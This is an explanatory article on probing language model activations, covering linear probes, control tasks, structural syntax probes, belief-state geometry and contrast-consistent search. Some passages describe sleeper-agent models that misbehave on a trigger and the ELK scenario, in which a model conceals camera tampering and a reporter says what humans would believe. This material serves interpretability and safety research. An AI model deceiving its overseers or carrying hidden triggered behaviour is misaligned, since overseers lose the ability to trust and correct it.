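# Structured and unsupervised probes of language model activations, and whether they recover what a model believes

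## What probes are and how structured probes differ

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers run text through a language model, record the numbers it computes, and train the probe to predict a property of the text from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's popularity to a series of papers from 2015 onwards, most of them about linguistic properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

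Most probes learn from examples with known answers. Others search for a pattern that the information must form if the activations contain it. The best-known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. Without using known answers, it looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. If such a probe worked as hoped, it could recover what a model believes even where the model's output is false or no person can check it. Researchers disagree about whether any existing probe does this, and the answer depends on details of how probes work.

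### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

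Each layer does two things. An attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. Keller and Eisenmann give the word "bat": its vector might at first carry features of both sport and animals, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After attention, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Barez and colleagues write the two steps as additions. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h at layer ℓ is

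h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. The vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written to it. At the top of the stack, a last step turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation here means the vector at one layer for one token. To study a whole statement, researchers often use the activation of its last token, because attention can carry information from all the earlier words to that position.

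### A linear probe in two dimensions

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θᵀφ + b).

Here φ is the activation, θ contains one weight for each entry of φ, and θᵀφ is the weighted sum of those entries. The offset is b, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a truth probe, p is the probability that the statement is true. Training uses activations labeled "true" or "false" and adjusts θ and b to bring p as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

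Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose six statements have the activations below, and training has produced θ = (0, 1) and b = 0.5, so the probe uses only the second entry.

| Statement | Activation φ | Label | θᵀφ + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | true | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| B | (−5, 2) | true | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| C | (0, 0) | true | 0.5 | 0.62 |
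| D | (0, 1) | false | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| E | (−5, −1) | false | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| F | (5, −2) | false | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. If p above 0.5 counts as "true", the probe gets five of the six right, or 83%. No other straight line would do better, since D lies inside triangle ABC.

Accuracy depends on the threshold. With b = −2.5, the probe would classify only statement A as true and accuracy would fall to 67%, even though the direction θ and the order of the six scores would not change. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order. It is the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three true and three false statements form nine pairs, and the true statement scores higher in every pair except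 C against D. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, for either value of b. A probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements because its threshold is in the wrong place.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same six points without their labels. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The method is much older than current language models. Barez and colleagues note that Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to track how the hidden states of a small recurrent network changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

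In the example, PCA returns the first entry, which accounts for 85% of the total variance. Suppose this entry tracks the length of the statement. Ranking the six statements by it gives an AUROC of 0.5 (counting ties as half), which is no better than guessing. The entry that carries truth is only the second component. PCA's first component tracks truth only when truth is the main thing that differs between the activations. PCA also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", because a direction and its reverse explain the same variance.

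### Labels and relations

Whether a probe uses labels is separate from whether it must satisfy a relation among activations, though writers often conflate the two. A relation here is a condition that ties particular activations to each other, such as "the scores of these two must add up to 1", whereas a label ties a single activation to an answer from outside. Every probe is fitted to many activations, but that alone does not impose a relation among them.

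An ordinary linear probe is trained to match each activation to its own label, with no required relation between activations. The syntax-tree probe of John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) is also trained on labels, which are the known grammatical trees of sentences, but it requires the distances between the words of a sentence to match their distances in the tree. PCA uses no labels and imposes no such relation. CCS also uses no labels, but it requires the two halves of a contrast pair (the same question completed with each of two opposite answers) to get confident and opposite truth values.

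Probes don't divide cleanly into those that use labels and those that don't. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call CCS "more unsupervised" than standard probing but point out that it still requires data sets with clear positive and negative cases. Someone has to write the two opposite answers, though they don't have to mark which is correct.

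The term "structured probe" has no settled definition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, use it for top-down tools that look for complex features such as representations of truth, with CCS as their main example. They contrast these with simple linear probes, which may give local insight into single features, whereas structured probes "can uncover global patterns". This usage groups probes by what they look for and how ambitious they are. It does not say whether the structure lies in the missing labels or in the relation. A narrower definition keeps the axes apart: a structured probe is one fitted to satisfy a stated relation among many activations, with labels or without. On that definition CCS and the syntax-tree probe are both structured and PCA is not. (Hewitt and Manning called their own method a "structural probe", which is a name for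 that one method.)

### What an accurate probe leaves open

If a supervised probe reaches 95% accuracy on new statements, the activations contain enough information to predict the labels with a weighted sum. But the model may not use this information when it produces its output.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the property the probe was trained to detect. One reason is that each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, and later layers don't have to remove information that is no longer useful. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information, which a probe can find even though the rest of the computation never uses it. Another reason is that properties can be correlated. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, for example, so a probe for nouns may be detecting common words. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate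 hypotheses, and should test these by other means, chiefly by altering the activation and checking whether the output changes.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, though the surveys differ on this. Bereska and Gavves argue that if the linear representation hypothesis holds, meaning that networks store features as directions, a linear probe's failure suggests that the model does not represent the feature. A more complex probe's success would then show only that the feature could be computed from what the model does represent. Barez and colleagues list concluding from low probe accuracy that a property "is not encoded" among the improper uses of probing. The disagreement is about how far to rely on the hypothesis, and it is a good reason to report a failed probe only as a failure of that kind of probe.

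For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, completed it once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the average activations as a probe direction. This detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although the question-answer pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. A reliable correlation is enough for detection, but not for a claim about what a model believes, since a belief presumably helps produce what the model says and does.

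### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from data, so a powerful enough one may learn the task on its own. This problem comes before the question of whether the model uses the information a probe finds. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a probe memorises that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb", as in a dictionary, without using any information about the word's grammatical role.

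Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and they relabelled the whole corpus accordingly, so that each word carried its arbitrary tag in every sentence. This is the control task. It has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as the real task, but the tags have no connection with grammar, and a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

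selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on recurrent layers. The first of its two contextual layers gave these results for part-of-speech tagging:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
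| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes performed almost equally well on the real task. But the large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual remedy for an overly flexible probe, did not reliably help.

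Selectivity also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), which other researchers had read as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer have easier access to the word's identity and rely on it. They also tested a baseline network with random, untrained weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. A probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy, nearly as high as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

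Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they do not resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for words it has not met. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the premise that only the probe can learn the random tags. Its method gives the language model the tagging task through a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would have made it the least selective method, but other tests in the same paper ranked it as the most selective. Selectivity is probably best treated as a measure of one shortcut, memorising words, in simple probes trained on fixed activations.

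Other datasets allow other shortcuts, so they need different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. Selectivity against the second control, measured with AUROC instead of accuracy, was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so these probes were detecting something besides position. A truth probe could likewise score well by detecting something that correlates with truth in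 its training statements.

### When the labels run out

All of this assumes that someone can label the real task correctly, as people can for parts of speech. AI safety researchers worry about the case where a model holds information its supervisors lack. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

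Their opening example, which also appears on LessWrong's *eliciting latent knowledge* page, is a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses these predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever happens in the room. The model may well represent the tampering internally, but the predicted picture does not show it, so a person who judges by the picture will approve. The problem is to get the model to report what it has represented. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output expresses it.

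A natural approach is to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about the situation from the model's internal state, on cases where people know the answer. A reporter would pass this training if it gave the answer that is true according to the model, but also if it predicted what a human questioner would believe and gave that instead. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training with human answers gives no reason to prefer the first kind of reporter, since the two agree on every question that people answer correctly.

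Labelling errors can also lead a supervised probe away from the truth. Suppose labellers mislabel 20 of 1,000 statements, and a model's activations contain both a direction for truth and a direction for what the labellers would say. A probe along the truth direction agrees with 980 labels, while one along the labellers' direction agrees with all 1,000, so supervised training favours the second. More careful labelling narrows this gap, but the truth direction never matches more labels than the labellers' direction does. For statements the labellers cannot judge, there are no trustworthy labels. A supervised probe can still be trained on easy statements and applied to hard ones, but its success then depends on which direction it has found, and testing it on easy statements cannot determine this.

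An unsupervised probe with a built-in relation is attractive when people can't label statements as true or false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes the goal as finding patterns in activations that "robustly track the true state of the world", especially where the output is untrusted. A person who doesn't know whether a statement is true can still require that the statement and its negation get opposite values. This relation can replace the labels if truth satisfies it and the other things a model represents, including the opinions of its labellers, do not satisfy it equally well.

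## Probes that look for a shape: syntax trees and belief states

A probe that looks for a relation is easiest to evaluate when researchers already know what it should find. Linguists have drawn parse trees for thousands of English sentences, and a computer can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would infer from artificial data. In both cases, researchers predicted a geometric shape and then looked for it in a network's activations.

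### Distances in a parse tree

A parse tree links the words of a sentence according to its grammar. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Here "was" comes right after "store", but the tree links it to "chef", because the chef is out of food. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the tree, because two words are at distance 1 exactly when a link joins them.

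Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether two language models arrange their activations to match these distances. One was ELMo and the other was BERT, a transformer from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words. Neither model saw parse trees in training. Activations carry much besides grammar, so the probe learns a matrix B that maps each activation h to a new vector Bh, and it measures the squared distance between two words there:

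‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j)).

Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ_ℓ (1/|s_ℓ|²) Σ_(i,j) | d_T(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |.

Here ℓ runs over the training sentences, |s_ℓ| is the number of words in sentence ℓ, and d_T(w_i, w_j) is the distance between two of its words in the tree. Dividing by |s_ℓ|² keeps long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating. The same B must fit every pair of words in every sentence. The training targets are distances between words, so no individual word has its own target.

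In the sentence "Dogs often bark", the syntax tree links both "dogs" and "often" to "bark", so "dogs" and "often" are two steps apart although they stand next to each other. Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 1) for "dogs", (0, 1, 2) for "often" and (0, 0, 3) for "bark", where the third entry is the word's position. Let B keep only the first two entries.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, all entries | Squared distance after B |
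|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, often | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dogs, bark | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| often, bark | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With all three entries, the errors are 1, 4 and 1. The objective counts each pair in both orders and divides by 3², so the sentence contributes 12/9, or about 1.33. Applying B reduces this contribution to 0.

To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the words. It can be found by linking the closest pair and then repeatedly adding the next-shortest link, skipping any that would close a loop. With distances computed from all entries, this links "often" to "bark" and then "dogs" to "often", which follows the word order and gets only one of the two links right. With distances computed after applying B, it links both "dogs" and "often" to "bark", as the grammar requires. *A Tale of a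 Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree, so they need not be exact.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason open, but geometry suggests one. Any tree can be laid out so that each link has length one and is at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. Plain distances can't match the number of links when a word has three or more neighbours, because the word would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible.

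### Scores and baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on newspaper sentences with hand-made parse trees. They measured the share of correct links in the predicted tree and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Input to the probe | Correct links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
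| Averages of these vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on these vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The probe can't build trees from just any informative vectors. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no information about context or position, it does worse than linking each word to the next. But it scores 59.8% on a recurrent layer with random weights, compared with 77% on trained ELMo, so only the 17-point difference is evidence that ELMo's training produced tree structure.

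The trees also occupy few of the activation's dimensions. A matrix B with 64 or 128 rows did as well as a full square matrix with 1,024 rows, the number of entries in an ELMo or BERT-large activation. Researchers still use this set-up, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses 64 rows.

Distances don't show which of two linked words governs the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to match the squared length ‖Bh‖² to a word's depth, its number of steps from the root of the tree. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it picked the correct root in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained recurrent layer. Neither probe identifies the type of link (subject, object and so on). The "polar probe", which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies alongside the structural probe, identifies both type and direction.

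### Grammar without meaning

The probe might get some distances right from what words mean. Dogs bark, so a probe could place "dogs" near "bark" without any information about subjects and verbs. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this by replacing words in ordinary test sentences with invented ones that had the same part of speech and ending, producing sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". For example, "Dogs often bark" might become "Glorps often drimp", with the same parse tree. They trained the probes only on ordinary sentences, using activations from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT).

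Every probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the rank correlation of distances with that of a baseline tree made of the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

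They also tested a "perceptron probe", which is trained to predict the whole tree instead of matching each distance. Its share of correct links fell by 15.4 points on average across the three models, but with BERT it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only word vectors and positions.

So the probes use both grammar and meaning. If they had used only grammar, and the models had handled the grammar of the nonsense sentences as well as that of ordinary ones, the scores would not have changed. BERT's remaining lead suggests that its activations also contain grammatical information that doesn't depend on familiar words. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because invented words are unfamiliar to the model as well as to the probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what BERT has learned. They say that the probes may be at fault, and that a fair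 test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, which they had too few invented words to do.

They also point out that simplified trees are much easier for a probe to guess. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or link types, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 link types, there are over a billion.

### Belief states in a small transformer

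Parse trees come from linguists, and a model might represent grammar in some other way that works just as well. With artificial data, researchers can calculate what a good predictor must track. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a data source that is always in one of several states, but an observer sees only the tokens it emits. At each step, fixed probabilities determine which token it emits and which state it moves to next.

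An observer who knows these probabilities can work out how likely each hidden state of the data source is, given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call the resulting probability distribution a "belief state". A belief state in this sense is not a statement that a model takes to be true.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its hidden state is its place in this cycle. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown place and sees a 1. The probability of starting at the fixed 1 is 1/3, and the probability of starting at the random bit and getting a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. The table gives the belief state after some short sequences.

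| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For any such source the update is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**).

The row vector η is the current belief state and x is the new token. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

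The first and last rows of the table give the same prediction for the next token but different belief states. After "0, 1" the observer knows that the token after next will be 0, which the observer doesn't know at the start. A transformer trained only to predict the next token will therefore predict later tokens better if its activations represent such cases differently. For this reason, Shai and colleagues predicted that activations would encode the whole belief state.

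With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. The main source Shai and colleagues studied, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated the belief state for every input sequence, then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c for which Wa + c comes closest to the belief state, where a is the 64-entry activation in the last layer. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

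The belief-state probe is supervised in the ordinary way, since each activation has its own target. The regression tests the prediction that the points form a fractal, but doesn't require them to.

A regression from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce almost any picture, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data, and the other 80% still formed the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the activations, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. Earlier in training, the figure was blurrier and the error larger, so the network's architecture alone did not produce the fractal.

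In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state through a linear map, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the fitted points followed distances between belief states closely (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31). No single layer contained this geometry, which appeared only when the activations of all layers were joined into one long vector.

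### Whether the network uses the shape

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the belief states to make its predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They shifted activations so that the probe's reading moved from one belief state to another, then compared the network's predictions with those the new belief state implies. They did this for ordinary least squares (the unpenalised regression that Shai and colleagues used), ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large weights), and distributed alignment search (DAS), which picks directions by their effect on the output.

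| Method | Error in reading the belief state | Error in predictions after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe had almost no effect on the output. The formula for a probe's weight on a single direction in the activations explains why. If the data vary along that direction with variance σ² and covariance c with the target, the weight is

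w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where λ is the size of the ridge penalty, n is the number of examples, and ordinary least squares has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.00001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 100. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01. The penalty removes the huge weight on a direction that hardly varies. On the Mess3 network, 91.5% of the squared weight of the unpenalised probe lay on a single direction with almost no variance.

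The network does use information about belief states, but mostly along directions other than those that show the fractal most clearly. Testing on held-out sequences would not have revealed this, because the unpenalised probe still read belief states about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe there. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty based on its results in the intervention test, so a penalty alone doesn't guarantee that a probe finds directions the network uses.

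Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six language models with no special training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes on the last quarter of the sequence recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled targets gave very low values. But R² was also surprisingly high for three of the four families of sources when the prompts contained only short-range patterns, so a high R² alone is weaker evidence than it seems.

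The interventions are stronger evidence. Balcells and colleagues fitted a second regression, from belief states to activations, and used it to insert a different belief state. In the last third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions close to those the inserted belief state implies. Inserting a random belief state did not. Since a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, those probabilities alone may account for the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

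All of these studies began with known hidden states, which real text doesn't provide. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without knowing what the corners should stand for. Levinson found 13 candidate groups of features. Positions near a corner predicted clearly better than any single feature in only three groups, and positions in the interior did so in four. Features can happen to span such a shape without encoding probabilities over anything, and Levinson calls the results preliminary.

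### Searching for concepts by their relations

Kaarel Hänni, writing on LessWrong for a small research team, proposed a general version of this search. The method starts with a concept and a list of relations that the concept should satisfy, turns each relation into a term of a loss function, and looks for the model feature with the lowest total loss. His main example is CCS, which uses the relation between a statement and its negation. He also includes the structural probe as a partly supervised case, because its training data give the distances between words but not the vectors that B should produce.

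The idea resembles Ramsification, a philosophical technique that defines a theory's new terms by their role in the theory. In Hänni's toy theory, electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" then mean whatever makes these sentences most nearly true. But he notes that some contrived meaning will probably fit the sentences very well. He suggests considering only features that a trained model has learned, since these are more likely to be natural concepts. If a few relations are enough to find a feature among them, he argues, the concept must be natural to the model. A probe that needs thousands of labels gives weaker evidence of this.

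Some of Hänni's other examples don't involve truth. In a model that simulates physics, researchers could look for quantities that stay constant over time but differ between situations, and check whether they include energy and momentum. In a game-playing model, they could look for a value that equals the highest value among the available moves. Hänni's team had not yet run these experiments when he wrote the post.

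Hänni's example of preferences shows that a relation can fit quantities other than the one sought. A model's utility for a lottery should be the average of its utilities for the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For an even chance of an apple or a melon, that is half the utility of the apple plus half that of the melon. But Hänni notes that the expected value of any random variable follows the same rule, including the prize's weight or price. A search that used only this relation might therefore return the weight of the fruit instead of the model's utility for it.

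A structural match therefore shows that the activations contain some feature with the required relations. It is weaker evidence for a particular concept when many other features would match equally well. The Mess3 fractal is a very specific prediction, but both belief states and next-token probabilities match it. Shai and colleagues could separate the two only by using a source for which they differ.

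## Contrast-consistent search: the method and its first results

CCS answers yes-no questions using only a model's activations, without the model's own answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, expected that few features other than truth would take opposite values for a statement and its negation. But this relation is much less specific than a parse tree or a fractal, so the evidence that CCS finds truth has to come from comparing the probe's answers with known correct answers.

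### Contrast pairs

The input to CCS is a set of contrast pairs. Each pair is one question written out twice, with opposite answers. In an example from Burns and colleagues, both texts ask whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The text x⁺ ends with the answer "positive" and x⁻ ends with "negative". Other datasets use "yes" and "no", or two whole sentences.

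The model processes the two halves separately. The researchers record the activation of the last token in each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

### Subtracting the averages

The two activations differ because one text ends with "yes" and the other with "no", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is usually much larger. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes most of the raw difference to the added word.

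Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation of all the "yes" texts, μ⁺, and the average of all the "no" texts, μ⁻, and subtract each average from its own half:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

They also rescale each half, which they found less important. The table shows the subtraction for two questions, using invented activations with two entries each. The first entry tracks the ending of the text, and the second tracks whether the text is true.

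| Question | Correct answer | φ(x⁺) | φ(x⁻) | φ̃(x⁺) | φ̃(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Here μ⁺ is (5, 0) and μ⁻ is (−5, 0), so subtracting them removes the difference due to the ending and leaves the difference due to truth. Subtracting a single average of all four texts would change nothing, because that average is (0, 0).

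The subtraction preserves information about truth only if the correct answer varies between questions. If "yes" were correct for both questions, both "yes" texts would have the activation (5, 1), which would also be their average, so the subtraction would leave (0, 0). Burns and colleagues avoided this by using labels to select equal numbers of questions for each answer, although they trained the probe without them.

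### The loss

The probe is an ordinary linear probe on the normalised activations:

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b).

Write p⁺ for its value on x⁺ and p⁻ for its value on x⁻. If these are the probabilities that the two texts are true, they should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A probe could reduce this loss to zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss penalises this by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be small:

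L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of the two losses, averaged over all contrast pairs. For a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
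| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term penalizes the degenerate solution that the other allows. Setting both probabilities to 0.5 satisfies the consistency term but gives a confidence loss of 0.25, while setting both to 0 satisfies the confidence term but gives a consistency loss of 1.

The loss also shows why the averages must be subtracted. On the raw activations in the cat example, a probe with θ = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives 0.993 and 0.007 for both questions. Its loss is nearly perfect, about 0.00004, even though it answers "yes" to everything. On the normalised activations, the same probe gives 0.5 and 0.5. A probe with θ = (0, 1) does better, with a loss of 0.07, and lengthening θ to (0, 3) reduces the loss to 0.002.

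But subtracting averages removes only the constant effect of the ending. Suppose another entry is +1 for texts that end with "yes" and −1 for texts that end with "no", except that a random 2% of texts have the opposite sign. The averages are 0.96 and −0.96, so subtraction usually leaves 0.04 and −0.04, whose signs still reveal the ending. A probe with a weight of 100 on this entry outputs 0.98 for the "yes" text and 0.02 for the "no" text in about 96% of pairs. Its average loss is only about 0.06, although it answers "yes" to nearly every question. Only experiments can show whether real activations contain such an entry. Even if the ending disappears completely, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

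The confidence loss is asymmetric. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.02, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, although both pairs are equally far from adding up to 1. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring, so both pairs have a total loss of 0.02. They also found that the confidence term does more than prevent the solution where both probabilities are 0.5, because accuracy still fell when they removed the term and blocked that solution in other ways.

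Gradient descent can reach different solutions depending on where it starts, so Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. Choosing the run this way requires no labels.

### Predictions and the missing sign

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". They may differ slightly, so the prediction is their average:

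p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

For 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A value above 0.5 would mean "yes" if a high p meant "true", but the method doesn't guarantee that it does. The last two rows of the loss table both have a loss of 0. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p and the prediction of 0.85 into 0.15, and a perfectly confident and consistent probe still has a loss of 0. Because of this sign ambiguity, training splits the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes".

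Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one. This uses the test labels to make a single binary choice, and it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. A probe that gets 40% right is reported as 60%, and one that guessed at random, independently on each of 400 test questions, would score about 52% on average.

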